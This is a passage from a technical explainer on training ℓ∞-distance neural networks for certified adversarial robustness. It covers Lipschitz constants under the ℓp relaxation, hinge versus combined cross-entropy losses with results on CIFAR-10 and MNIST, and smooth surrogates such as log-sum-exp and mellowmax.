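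A more serious limitation is that the networks were measured after training. Their weights had by then adjusted to p = ∞, and no network has those weights while it is training at p = 8. A network at that earlier stage has had little time to move away from its initial weights, so its Lipschitz constant may well be lower. It could also be higher, because at p = 8 a network can enlarge its margins by increasing its amplification, an option that disappears as p grows.

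Resetting p may also have inflated the result through mean-shift normalisation. ℓp distances are larger at p = 8 than at p = ∞, so if the networks kept running averages collected at p = ∞, subtracting them would leave a positive offset in every neuron of a layer. A shared offset makes the distances in the next layer more nearly equal and brings that layer closer to its worst case. It is unclear whether the networks kept these averages, because the description of the experiment includes only the fact that the parameters stayed the same.

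Finally, the objective measures the change in one score at a time. If a perturbation raises all ten scores by similar amounts, the measured constant is large even though the margin barely changes. Zhang and colleagues don't report a figure for the margin, so 123.5 may overstate how easily a perturbation changes the network's answer. That figure is still good evidence that the relaxed network is far from 1-Lipschitz.

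### Repeating the check during training

Measuring the network while it trains can reduce these uncertainties, but little is known about what such measurements would show. According to Luo and colleagues, how Lipschitz constants change during training is an open problem for neural networks in general.

They also give a simple numerical method that uses automatic differentiation and an optimiser such as Adam to search for the input with the steepest slope. They used it to verify the constants of common activation functions, including the sigmoid (1/4) and the softmax (1/2), both of which earlier papers had given as 1. On a relaxed distance network, an unrestricted search could drift towards inputs with very large, nearly equal values, where the slope approaches the bound for any weights. The search therefore has to stay close to real images.

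A practical version for the CIFAR-10 network goes as follows:

1. Set aside about 500 images and use the same ones throughout. Measure every 50 epochs, and more often when p starts to rise.
2. Keep p at its current value and switch the network to evaluation mode, so that mean-shift normalisation uses the running averages. If the attack raises a neuron's output for every image in the batch, subtracting the batch mean would cancel much of the change and make the constant look too small.
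3. For each image, compute the gradient of each of the ten scores with respect to the input and add up its absolute entries. The largest of the ten sums is the local slope, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.
4. Subtract the gradient of each rival's score from that of the correct class's score, add up the absolute entries of the difference and halve the sum. The largest result over the nine rivals is the slope that matters for the margin, on the same scale as K in the certificate.
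5. On some of the images, run the PGD search with 20 steps of ε/4 and ε = 1/255 for every class. Start from a small random perturbation, because at δ = 0 the absolute change is zero and has no usable derivative.
6. Record the average and the maximum of each quantity, and plot them beside e^(50.7/p).

The gradient sums give the exact slope at the image, while the PGD search can move to a steeper point nearby. Either may give the larger value. Both are lower bounds on the constant, so the larger one is the better estimate.

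The ratio must use the same units as the figure of 568, which applies to the first layer's input. If the training code divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 1/255 in a pixel reaches the first layer as 4/255, so the perturbation size in the ratio should be 4/255. Using 1/255 would make the constant appear four times too large.

The measured constants are an easy way to test the code. At p = ∞ none should exceed 1 by more than a rounding error, and at finite p none should exceed the calculated bound. A value above either limit points to a mistake in the units, the normalisation or the distance routine.

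Recording the sum of (|zᵢ| / ‖z‖ₚ)^(p−1) for each neuron also helps. The product of the largest sums in the six layers is an upper bound on the slope at that image, and it is usually much tighter than 568 if many neurons copy their inputs. The individual sums show where the amplification arises. At p = 8, hidden neurons with sums near 2.9 behave like maxima over many inputs, while neurons with sums near 1 depend on a single input.

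Both measurements take little compute. Computing ten gradients for each of 500 images takes 5,000 backward passes, a tenth of the number in one epoch of CIFAR-10 training. Running PGD on the same images takes 100,000 passes, about as many as in two epochs. Zhang and colleagues report 19.7 seconds per epoch on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, the gradient check would take about two seconds, the attack about 40 seconds, and an attack on all 10,000 test images around 13 minutes.

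PGD becomes less reliable as p rises, because it stops moving a pixel once that pixel's gradient rounds to zero. A low measurement at p = 500 may therefore reflect a weak attack. But the calculated bound there is only about 1.11, which is probably tighter than anyone needs. Measurement is most useful up to about p = 100, where the bound is much further above 1.

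## Why hinge-loss training then misses certified accuracy

A large Lipschitz constant during training does not directly harm the finished network, which uses exact maxima and has a constant of one. It matters only if it leads training to poor weights. Zhang and colleagues argue in the follow-up paper that it does, because the original method minimises the hinge loss, which measures margins without regard to the constant.

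### Ruling out the architecture

In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, the six-layer CIFAR-10 network classified only 65.51% of its training images correctly, so its certified accuracy on those images was at most 65.51%. Zhang and colleagues show that the architecture in general can do better, using the nearest-neighbour network introduced earlier, whose second layer picks out the closest training example of each class.

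Write dᵢ for the distance from the input to training example i, which the first layer computes. In the second layer, the neuron for class j has a weight of C for the examples of its own class, a weight of 0 for all others, and a bias of −C, where C is four times the largest pixel value. No distance exceeds C/2, so the largest term in this neuron is always C − dᵢ for the nearest example of class j. Its output is therefore

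−min dᵢ, taken over the examples of class j.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that C = 4, and an image is at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from two cat images and 0.4 from the only dog image. The cat neuron outputs max(3.7, 3.5, 0.4) − 4 = −0.3, and the dog neuron outputs max(0.3, 0.5, 3.6) − 4 = −0.4. The network classifies the image as a cat with a margin of 0.1, which certifies a radius of 0.05.

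On a training example, the correct class scores 0. If the classes lie more than 2r apart, every other class scores below −2r, so the network certifies 100% of the training set at radius r.

Real datasets meet this condition by a clear margin. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. These measurements give r = 0.369 for MNIST, above 0.3, the larger of the usual test radii. The 0.106 for CIFAR-10 comes from the same measurements. The paper makes an exception for a handful of very noisy images, and the construction might lose a few certificates because of them.

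The theorem does not quite settle the question for the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, because the constructions need wider layers than that network has. For CIFAR-10, the two-layer construction needs 50,000 hidden neurons and about 154 million weights, compared with 121 million weights in the trained network. A deeper version spreads the training examples over the layers. Each hidden layer computes the input's distances to a new group of examples, updates the best score so far for each class, and passes on two copies of the input. With six layers, this version needs up to 16,154 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 5120 in the trained network.

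Two experiments nevertheless suggest that network size was not the main obstacle. Extending the network from six to ten layers raised its training accuracy only from 65.51% to 68.84%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the six-layer architecture and changed the loss, the best certified accuracy on the training set rose by about ten percentage points.

Class separation is much less informative about new images. A test image of a cat can lie 0.5 from the nearest dog and 0.6 from the nearest cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment and distinguishes it from the problem of separation. The measured distance also doesn't indicate how robust training can make a network in practice. In experiments on robustness to image corruptions, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best training radius on CIFAR-10 was less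 than a fifth of the value suggested by the separation.

### The hinge loss and its threshold

For a single training example, the hinge loss is

max(θ − margin, 0),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Below the threshold θ, the loss falls by one unit for each unit of margin gained. Above θ it is zero, and so is its gradient, so the example no longer influences the weights.

The certificate for an exact ℓ∞-distance net requires a margin of 2ε, so θ should be at least 2ε, which is 16/255 for ε = 8/255. If θ is slightly larger than this and the loss reaches zero on every training example, the network has 100% certified accuracy on its training set.

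With a Lipschitz constant of K, a margin of θ guarantees a radius of only θ/(2K). The bound of 568 at p = 8 raises the margin needed at 8/255 to about 35.6, and even the average local constant of 123.5, measured on finished networks, raises it to about 7.7. The original method used a threshold of 80/255. An image with that margin has zero loss, but a constant of 123.5 guarantees it a radius of only 0.32/255, so the decision boundary could lie less than a third of one brightness step away.

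Zhang and colleagues build their explanation on this gap:

1. While p is small, the network can raise margins above θ by amplifying small differences between images. It does not have to move the images far from the decision boundary.
2. Those examples then have zero loss, and training does nothing more to separate them.
3. As p rises, the network amplifies less and the margins shrink. If a margin of 80/255 shrank in proportion as the constant fell from 123.5 to 1, only 0.65/255 would remain, far below the 16/255 that the certificate needs.
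4. The examples have a positive loss again, but the gradients now reach too few weights to repair the solution.

No fixed threshold suits both ends of this process. A threshold of 16/255 is right for the exact network but far too easy to reach at p = 8. A threshold of 35.6 would suit the worst case at p = 8 but is impossible to reach in the exact network. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so any two images are at most 1 apart, and two images with different labels cannot both have margins above 1 in that network.

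### What happened on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained the original network with the original settings and counted the training images whose final margin exceeded the threshold of 80/255. Only 1.62% did, or about 810 of 50,000. After training for 4000 epochs, five times as long as usual, the share was still below 2.5%.

They also tracked this share throughout the long run. It dropped sharply when p began to rise and did not recover while p was increasing.

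In a review of both papers, appliedAI, a German AI organisation, likewise reads the small number of zero-loss examples as a sign of poor training. But the 1.62% figure makes the result look worse than it is. A margin of 80/255 in the exact network certifies a radius of 40/255, five times the test radius. An image needs only a margin above 16/255 to count towards certified accuracy at 8/255, and 33.30% of the test images had one.

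Some of the shortfall is also unavoidable. The closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about 54/255 apart. If both had a certified radius of 40/255, their certified regions would overlap, and the network would have to assign two labels to the inputs in the overlap. Zero loss on the whole training set is therefore impossible at θ = 80/255, even for the nearest-neighbour network.

Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at a hinge threshold of about 6ε, or 48/255. Smaller thresholds reduced it, although 2ε should be enough for an exact network. Certified accuracy on the test images fell too. Overfitting cannot explain the drop on the training images, because a network that only overfitted would do well on them.

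For the other test radii, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best threshold under the original training method:

| Dataset | ε | Minimum threshold, 2ε | Best threshold | Best threshold as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 32/255 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 80/255 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 | 8 |

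The best threshold is above the minimum in all five cases. This fits the explanation, since a higher threshold means examples contribute to the loss for longer while the network's Lipschitz constant is large.

### How the perturbation size drops out of the loss

The high threshold has a cost of its own. If almost every margin is below θ, the maximum in the hinge loss almost never takes effect, and the average loss is approximately

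average of (θ − margin) = θ − average margin.

The threshold θ is now only an added constant, so it does not affect the gradient. Neither does ε, which enters the loss only through θ. Training therefore maximises the average margin.

A higher average margin does not always mean higher certified accuracy. Suppose network A classifies ten images correctly with a margin of 20/255 each, while network B classifies five of them correctly with margins of 60/255 and misclassifies the other five with margins of −10/255. At ε = 8/255, A certifies all ten images and B certifies five. But B has the higher average margin, 25/255 against 20/255. With θ = 80/255, B also has the lower average hinge loss, 55/255 against 60/255. With θ = 20/255, A has the lower loss, 0 against 15/255.

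The linear loss falls by the same amount for each extra unit of margin, whether that unit brings an image past 16/255, goes to an image that has already passed, or slightly improves one that the network has no prospect of classifying correctly. Certified accuracy rises only in the first case.

The threshold still had some effect. On CIFAR-10 the best threshold rises with ε, which would not happen if all large thresholds produced equally good networks. As the best threshold rises from 32/255 to 80/255 and then 128/255, clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) falls from 60.33% to 56.80% and then 55.05%. The second drop is smaller, as expected if the loss is already nearly linear at 80/255. The threshold can also affect training in the early epochs, when many more margins exceed it.

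### Measured and inferred steps

The evidence is strong for some parts of this account. The bound of 568 is a theorem, and the attack found large constants around real images. Three other parts were observed directly: the margins collapsed after p started to rise, only a small share were above the threshold at the end, and low thresholds did harm.

The claim that images with zero loss lie close to the decision boundary at p = 8 is an inference. The large Lipschitz constant allows this but does not require it, and the constant was measured on finished networks reset to p = 8. Attacking the zero-loss images during the first 100 epochs would test the claim directly. If perturbations well below 8/255 changed the network's answers on most of these images, the first two steps of the explanation would hold.

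The collapse of the margins is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores shrink when a network amplifies less. Margins would then fall relative to a fixed threshold even if every image kept its distance from the decision boundary. At large p, the share of images with margins above 16/255 would be more informative, because the exact network needs that margin.

The claim that repair comes too late is also uncertain. By p = 32 the bound has fallen to 4.9, but a coordinate at 90% of the largest distance still gets about 4% of the leading coordinate's gradient, and Adam compensates for much of the difference. The network therefore has some opportunity to adjust while its Lipschitz constant is falling fastest. It has much less by p = 100, when the same coordinate gets only 0.003% of the leading coordinate's gradient.

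Going from six layers to ten raises the bound on the Lipschitz constant at p = 8 from 568 to about 40,600, so if a large constant is harmful, the deeper network might be expected to do worse. It did with purely random initial weights, reaching 58.72% training accuracy compared with 63.46% for the six-layer network. With identity-map initialisation, its training and test accuracy were slightly higher than the six-layer network's. This may be because layers that copy their inputs amplify very little, so the bound greatly overstates the identity-initialised network's constant. These are all clean accuracies, and the original paper gives no certified accuracy for the ten-layer networks.

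### Sparse gradients as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation does not involve the Lipschitz constant. Training at p = 8 finds weights that work well at p = 8. Raising p changes the function these weights compute, and training cannot adapt the weights to the change because the gradients become increasingly sparse. Certified accuracy would fall even if the relaxed network had a Lipschitz constant of one throughout.

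Sparse gradients can lower certified accuracy by this much. When Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without the relaxation, the identity-map initialisation or weight decay, it reached a certified accuracy of 7.02%. Adding only the relaxation raised this to 32.56%.

The 4000-epoch run is slight evidence against the simpler explanation, because five times as many updates should have helped more than they did if the gradients were merely weak. It does not rule out that explanation, since extra training helps little once gradients have rounded to zero. The harm from low thresholds also fits both explanations, because a lower threshold gives more examples a zero gradient, so the weights get even fewer updates.

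The two explanations also overlap, because the Lipschitz explanation relies on sparse gradients in its last step. They differ on whether training would still fail if the loss kept rewarding larger margins while the Lipschitz constant is high. Changing the loss but keeping the relaxation and its schedule tests this, because the gradients inside the neurons still become just as sparse.

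## Changing the loss to tolerate a large Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues considered the ℓp relaxation essential, so in the follow-up paper they kept it and changed the loss. The new loss combines cross-entropy, which keeps pushing margins up however large they already are, with a modified hinge loss that matters most near the end of training. It is not designed to lower the Lipschitz constant.

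### The combined loss

For an image x of class y and a network with scores g(x), the loss is

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1),

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

CE(z, y) = log(Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)) − z_y.

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class. Cross-entropy has no threshold, so a larger margin always lowers it, though by less and less. This is useful while p is small, because an image can then pass a fixed threshold and still lie next to the decision boundary.

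The factor s is a single number that training learns along with the weights. An ordinary network can rescale its scores through its last linear layer, but an exact ℓ∞-distance net cannot. Suppose the correct class scores 24/255 higher than each of the nine other classes. With s = 1, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 10.9%, barely above the 10% of a random guess. With s = 50, the probability is 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues start s at 1 and train it at a fifth of the normal learning rate to keep training stable. They can remove it after training because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest.

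The learned factor s may also reduce the benefit of amplification. With a fixed hinge threshold, a network can lower its loss by enlarging all its score differences. In the cross-entropy term, s can enlarge them instead, so the network gains little by increasing its own Lipschitz constant.

The other term is the hinge loss divided by θ and capped at 1. It equals 1 for every misclassified image, falls linearly as the margin rises from 0 to θ, and is zero beyond θ. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the cap. First, cross-entropy already trains the network on misclassified images, and its gradient involves all ten scores, while the hinge loss's gradient involves only two. Second, when p is large and training is difficult, misclassified images are unlikely ever to be certified. Third, the capped loss is closer to certified accuracy, which counts every failure equally, regardless of its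 size.

Decreasing the weight λ shifts the emphasis from cross-entropy to the hinge term. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, λ stays at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, while p = 8. It then falls exponentially to 0.0005 as p rises to 1000, roughly halving each time p doubles, and is zero in the last 50 epochs. λ decays because cross-entropy does not contain ε, so it raises margins regardless of whether they pass 2ε.

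Training cannot start with λ = 0, because the capped hinge term has no gradient for misclassified images, and an untrained network misclassifies most images. When Zhang and colleagues started with λ = 0, accuracy stayed at 10%. They note that TRADES and MMA, two losses from adversarial training (training on attacked images), also add a robustness term to cross-entropy, but for different reasons.

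### One image early and late in training

Suppose again that the correct class leads nine tied rivals. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + 9 · exp(−s · margin)).

Early in training, p = 8 and λ = 0.1. Suppose s = 1 and an image has a margin of 0.5. The hinge term is zero because the margin exceeds the threshold for this setting, θ = 48/255, or about 0.19. The original loss, with its threshold of 80/255, or about 0.31, would also be zero, and the image would have no further effect on training. But if the Lipschitz constant is 123.5, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured, a margin of 0.5 guarantees a radius of only about 0.5/255. In the new loss, the cross-entropy is 1.87 and contributes 0.187. Raising the margin to 5 would reduce that contribution to 0.006 and extend the guaranteed radius to about 5.2/255.

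This pressure depends on s. With s = 10, cross-entropy is already down to 0.06 at a margin of 0.5, so raising the margin further can reduce the loss only slightly. Cross-entropy therefore may not push images far enough from the boundary, even though it has no threshold.

In the last 50 epochs λ is zero, so only the capped hinge term remains. If the image now has a margin of 24/255, its loss is 0.5, and each further 1/255 of margin lowers the loss by 1/48. The loss would be 0 at a margin of 60/255 and 1 at −10/255, and the gradient would be zero in both cases. Only images with margins between 0 and 48/255 therefore contribute to the gradient in this phase.

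### Results

With the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, the median of eight runs. The longer schedule accounts for little of the gain, since the 800-epoch run reached 39.61%. Clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%.

Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 37.46% to 41.84%, less than certified accuracy did, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Part of the rise in certified accuracy may therefore come from margins that reflect the network's robustness more closely, rather than from greater robustness. The comparison is rough because the attack ran for 100 steps on the new networks and only 20 on the earlier ones.

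Zhang and colleagues also ran both losses at other perturbation sizes, each with the best threshold they found:

| Dataset | ε | θ, hinge loss | θ, combined loss | Certified, hinge loss | Certified, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 97.70% | 97.95% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 92.64% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 32/255 | 20/255 | 50.94% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80/255 | 48/255 | 33.30% | 40.06% |
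| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 80/255 | 19.28% | 29.04% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 increases with ε. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with their diagnosis, because they expect the hinge loss to train networks particularly badly when ε is large.

### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues compare five losses in an ablation on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tuned each loss's settings separately and report the median of five runs.

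| Loss | Settings | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with a threshold | θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Combined loss, fixed λ | θ = 48/255, λ = 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Combined loss, decaying λ | θ = 48/255, λ from 0.1 to 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

The hinge loss figures are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so they may come from the original experiment, which also used weight decay and a different schedule.

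Cross-entropy alone does no better than the hinge loss, possibly because both optimise nearly the same thing. With s = 1, cross-entropy is almost linear when the scores differ by only small fractions of 1, as they typically do in the exact network. Its gradient then raises the correct score relative to the average of all ten scores, by nearly the same amount for every image. As with the hinge loss at a high threshold, the gradient hardly depends on how close an image is to being certified.

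Cross-entropy with a threshold subtracts θ from the correct score before computing cross-entropy, which gives a smooth version of the hinge loss. The loss then depends on ε again through the choice of θ, but certified accuracy is only 1.6 points higher than with the hinge loss.

The combined loss with a fixed λ achieves 5.9 of the 6.8 points gained. Reducing λ during training adds another 0.8 points and makes the results less sensitive to the choice of λ. With λ fixed at 0.1, certified accuracy falls to 37.67%, although clean accuracy rises to 58.99%. With λ fixed at 0.005, certified accuracy is 37.03% and varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With a decaying λ, all 20 tested combinations of starting and final values gave more than 39% certified accuracy, and half gave at least 39.75%.

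The combined loss is more sensitive to the threshold, especially when θ is too low:

| Threshold θ | Multiple of ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24/255 | 3 | 35.23% |
| 32/255 | 4 | 38.47% |
| 40/255 | 5 | 39.55% |
| 48/255 | 6 | 40.06% |
| 56/255 | 7 | 39.46% |
| 64/255 | 8 | 39.05% |
| 72/255 | 9 | 38.68% |
| 80/255 | 10 | 38.31% |

The last row uses a threshold of 80/255, the same as the original hinge loss, and the combined loss still gains 5.0 points. Lowering the threshold to 6ε adds only another 1.75 points.

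### Testing the Lipschitz explanation

According to the Lipschitz explanation, hinge-loss training goes wrong because amplification lets images reach zero loss too early. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it should avoid this problem, yet using it alone brings no improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two losses are complementary. Cross-entropy works better while the Lipschitz constant is large but does not account for ε at the end of training, when the hinge loss works better because it does.

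The success of the fixed λ is compatible with their answer, because the emphasis can shift from cross-entropy towards the hinge term without a schedule for λ. While p is small, amplification can lift many margins above θ, and only cross-entropy has a gradient for those images. As p rises and the margins shrink, the hinge term becomes active again.

However, the ablation doesn't test cross-entropy with an uncapped hinge loss, so we can't separate the benefit of cross-entropy early in training from the benefit of the cap later. The cap stops the hinge term from training on misclassified images, which could help even if the relaxed network had a Lipschitz constant of one throughout.

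The result at θ = 80/255 suggests that the cap matters. If few margins exceed this threshold, as in the original network, the hinge term rewards additional margin equally for nearly all correctly classified images. The term is then no more closely tied to ε than before, but it no longer rewards changes to misclassified images. That could explain much of the 5.0 points, although cross-entropy may also have contributed.

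On the training images, the best threshold fell from about 6ε to nearly 2ε, the minimum that the certificate requires, and the highest certified accuracy rose by about ten points. This is the strongest evidence for the Lipschitz explanation, because failures of optimisation show up most directly on the training set. The best threshold for test images is still 6ε, three times the minimum. Continued interference from amplification could explain this, but a simpler possible reason is that margins tend to be smaller on new images, so training needs to leave some reserve.

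With that reserve, the loss can still be lower for a network that certifies fewer images. In the earlier comparison, network A certifies all ten of its images with margins of 20/255, while network B certifies five with margins of 60/255 and misclassifies the rest. At θ = 48/255, the capped hinge loss averages 0.58 for A and 0.50 for B. A has the lower loss only if θ is below 40/255.

At p = 8, the networks trained with the two losses have almost the same measured Lipschitz constant. The gain therefore does not appear to come from less amplification, which fits a loss designed to tolerate it. It also means that a network can amplify strongly at p = 8 and still reach a certified accuracy of 40%. A large constant is not sufficient for failure on MNIST either, where the network's bound at p = 8 is about 165 and the original hinge loss still reaches 92.64% at ε = 0.3.

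Sparse gradients alone do not explain the results well either. Gradients inside the network become equally sparse under both losses, yet certified accuracy differs by almost seven points. Sparse gradients may still limit how far any loss can improve these networks. A cleaner test of the Lipschitz explanation would keep the original hinge loss and use a smooth surrogate whose Lipschitz constant stays at one.

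### Losses that account for the constant

Networks built from constrained linear layers raise a similar problem. The work described here on their losses considers Euclidean perturbations, for which the certificate requires a margin above √2 · Kε. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss with this threshold and a cross-entropy loss that subtracts an offset, typically √2 · Kε, from the correct score and then divides all scores by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certification at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

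This is almost the same as cross-entropy with a threshold in the ablation, since dividing by a temperature t is equivalent to setting s = 1/t. One offset suits the whole of training when the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed, but in the relaxed distance network θ stayed at 32/255 while the bound on the constant fell from 568 to nearly 1. This difference may help to explain why cross-entropy with a threshold gained so little in the ablation.

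Newer Euclidean losses change how much each image influences training. GloRo adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small for certification, so ordinary cross-entropy also trains for the certificate. The logit-annealing loss of 2025 reduces the reward for images whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others. The capped hinge loss also stops rewarding large margins, but it stops training on misclassified images too.

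Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, build the constant into the loss itself. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a single score f(x), their loss is cross-entropy with the probability of the correct class set to

logistic((y · f(x)/K − ε) / σ), where σ = ε / log((1 − q)/q).

Dividing the score by K converts it into a distance in the input space, and the formula then subtracts the required radius ε. The slack parameter q controls how lenient the loss is toward images inside the margin. Doubling all of a network's scores also doubles K, so the ratio stays the same. Scaling up the scores alone therefore cannot lower this loss, though it can lower a hinge loss with a fixed threshold. A small penalty on K² keeps K from growing without limit.

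On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, one small convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% with this loss, compared with 59.6% with GloRo. The upper bound on its Lipschitz constant was 72.1 with this loss and 7.4 with GloRo. Another network reached 61.3% with a bound of 709. A large constant therefore need not prevent certification if the loss and the certificate both account for it. The benefit depends on the loss being replaced. For the SLL network, whose original loss already had similar properties, certified accuracy fell from 65.8% to 65.5%.

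The slack parameter q controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy. As Losch and colleagues raised q from 0.01 to 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% when q was 0.4.

A different approach keeps the Lipschitz constant at one and adjusts the temperature. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) cites *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune and colleagues, 2022) as an example of using the temperature to balance accuracy against robustness. *LiST* then points out that training can adjust the constant instead of the temperature, because dividing all scores by T also divides the constant by T.

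Their method sets aside 10% of the training images. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T at which the network's softmax probabilities best fit these images, then divides the permitted Lipschitz constant by T. The constant therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and rises when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to final constants of about 35, within 3% of each other.

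A network can fit probabilities well and still have small certified radii. Without an offset, the method certified 34.52% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, and an ablation in the same paper gives about 26%. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant of 4 certified 62.12%. When Chiron and colleagues added an offset of 3 to the loss, certified accuracy rose to 63.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.59% to 76.93%. As in the distance-net ablation, cross-entropy needed an extra term to favour the margins that certification requires.

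These percentages are not comparable with the distance network's 40.06%, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. The training problem also differs, because the constant in the Euclidean methods' loss belongs to the same kind of network that will later be certified, while the constant at p = 8 in the ℓp relaxation belongs to a function that training later replaces. Dividing the scores by that constant, which amounts to raising the threshold in step with it, would remove the reward for amplification, but the function would still change as p rises and the gradients would still become sparse.

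## Choosing a smooth surrogate whose Lipschitz constant stays at one

The ℓp norm inflates the Lipschitz constant, but several other smooth replacements for the maximum do not. One of them, log-sum-exp, would allow training with the original hinge loss while keeping the Lipschitz constant at one. The constants and worked numbers below are calculated from the formulas, except where a named paper reports an experiment.

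### Two conditions that rule out inflation

A function f of several inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most one if it meets two conditions:

- Raising any single input never lowers the output.
- Raising all inputs by the same amount t raises the output by at most t.

To see why, suppose that x and x′ differ by at most r in every coordinate. Then each entry of x′ is at most the matching entry of x plus r. By the first condition, f(x′) is at most the value of f after r is added to every entry of x. By the second condition, that value is at most f(x) + r. Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

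The average and every order statistic, including the maximum and minimum, meet both conditions. The plain ℓp norm fails the second, because raising d equal positive inputs by t raises their norm by d^(1/p) · t. The norm of these inputs is a fixed multiple of their maximum, so its excess over the maximum grows with the inputs and adds to the slope. An excess that stayed constant when all inputs rose by the same amount would not add to the slope.

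The table compares the surrogates for d inputs. The three power formulas assume that all inputs are positive.

| Surrogate | Formula | Sum of absolute derivatives | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ℓp norm | (Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p) | 1 to d^(1/p) | (d^(1/p) − 1) · max, too high |
| Log-sum-exp | (1/β) log Σ e^(βxᵢ) | 1 | log(d)/β, too high |
| Mellowmax | (1/β) log(Σ e^(βxᵢ) / d) | 1 | log(d)/β, too low |
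| Softmax-weighted average | Σ xᵢe^(βxᵢ) / Σ e^(βxᵢ) | 1 to more than 4 at d = 5120 | log(d)/β, too low |
| Normalised ℓp norm | (Σ xᵢ^p / d)^(1/p) | d^(−1/p) to 1 | (1 − d^(−1/p)) · max, too low |
| Negative-power minimum | (Σ xᵢ^(−p))^(−1/p) | d^(−1/p) to 1 | (1 − d^(−1/p)) · min, too low |

### Log-sum-exp and mellowmax

The sharpness β plays the role that p plays in the ℓp norm. The derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to xᵢ is

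e^(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βxⱼ),

which is the softmax weight of that input. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly one at every β. This is a different quantity from the softmax constant of 1/2 that Luo and colleagues verified, which measures in Euclidean length how fast the vector of weights changes.

The maximum of the three inputs used earlier, (0.2, −0.3, 0.7), is 0.7. At β = 2, log-sum-exp gives 0.904, with derivatives of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Raising all three inputs by 0.01 raises the output by exactly 0.01, whereas the ℓp version at p = 8 rose by 0.0114. At β = 10, the output is 0.7007, and the derivative for the largest input is 0.993.

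Mellowmax is log-sum-exp minus the constant log(d)/β, so it has the same derivatives. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for algorithms that repeatedly estimate the value of the best available action. They proved that it is a non-expansion in the ℓ∞ norm, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most one. Mellowmax approaches the maximum as β grows and the plain average as β approaches zero. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) relies on the same property when it approximates maxima and minima with electrical circuits.

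In a distance network, the choice between log-sum-exp and mellowmax hardly matters, because they differ only by an offset of log(d)/β, which acts like a bias. Mean-shift normalisation removes this offset from the hidden layers, and in the last layer it moves all ten scores equally. Mellowmax has a small practical advantage because the offset changes as β rises, and with log-sum-exp the running averages would have to adjust.

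#### A smooth ℓ∞ distance

The ℓ∞ distance is the maximum of the 2d values zᵢ and −zᵢ, where z = x − w. Applying log-sum-exp to these values gives

(1/β) log Σᵢ (e^(βzᵢ) + e^(−βzᵢ)),

which exceeds the true distance by at most log(2d)/β. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is

(e^(βzᵢ) − e^(−βzᵢ)) / Σⱼ (e^(βzⱼ) + e^(−βzⱼ)).

The absolute derivatives now add up to less than one, because the two terms for each coordinate partly cancel. If every coordinate distance equals a, the sum is tanh(βa), which is 0.995 when βa = 3, 0.76 when βa = 1 and 0.10 when βa = 0.1. Six layers with a slope of 0.76 each would attenuate a signal to about a fifth of its size.

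In the running example, x = (0.2, 0.7), w = (0.5, 0.1) and the true distance is 0.6. With β = 10, the surrogate outputs 0.605 and its derivatives have sizes 0.047 and 0.952. With β = 1, it outputs 1.50 and the sizes are 0.14 and 0.29, so their sum falls from about 1 to about 0.4. Most of the error in the output is a harmless offset, but the smaller sum means that the surrogate is less sensitive to its input.

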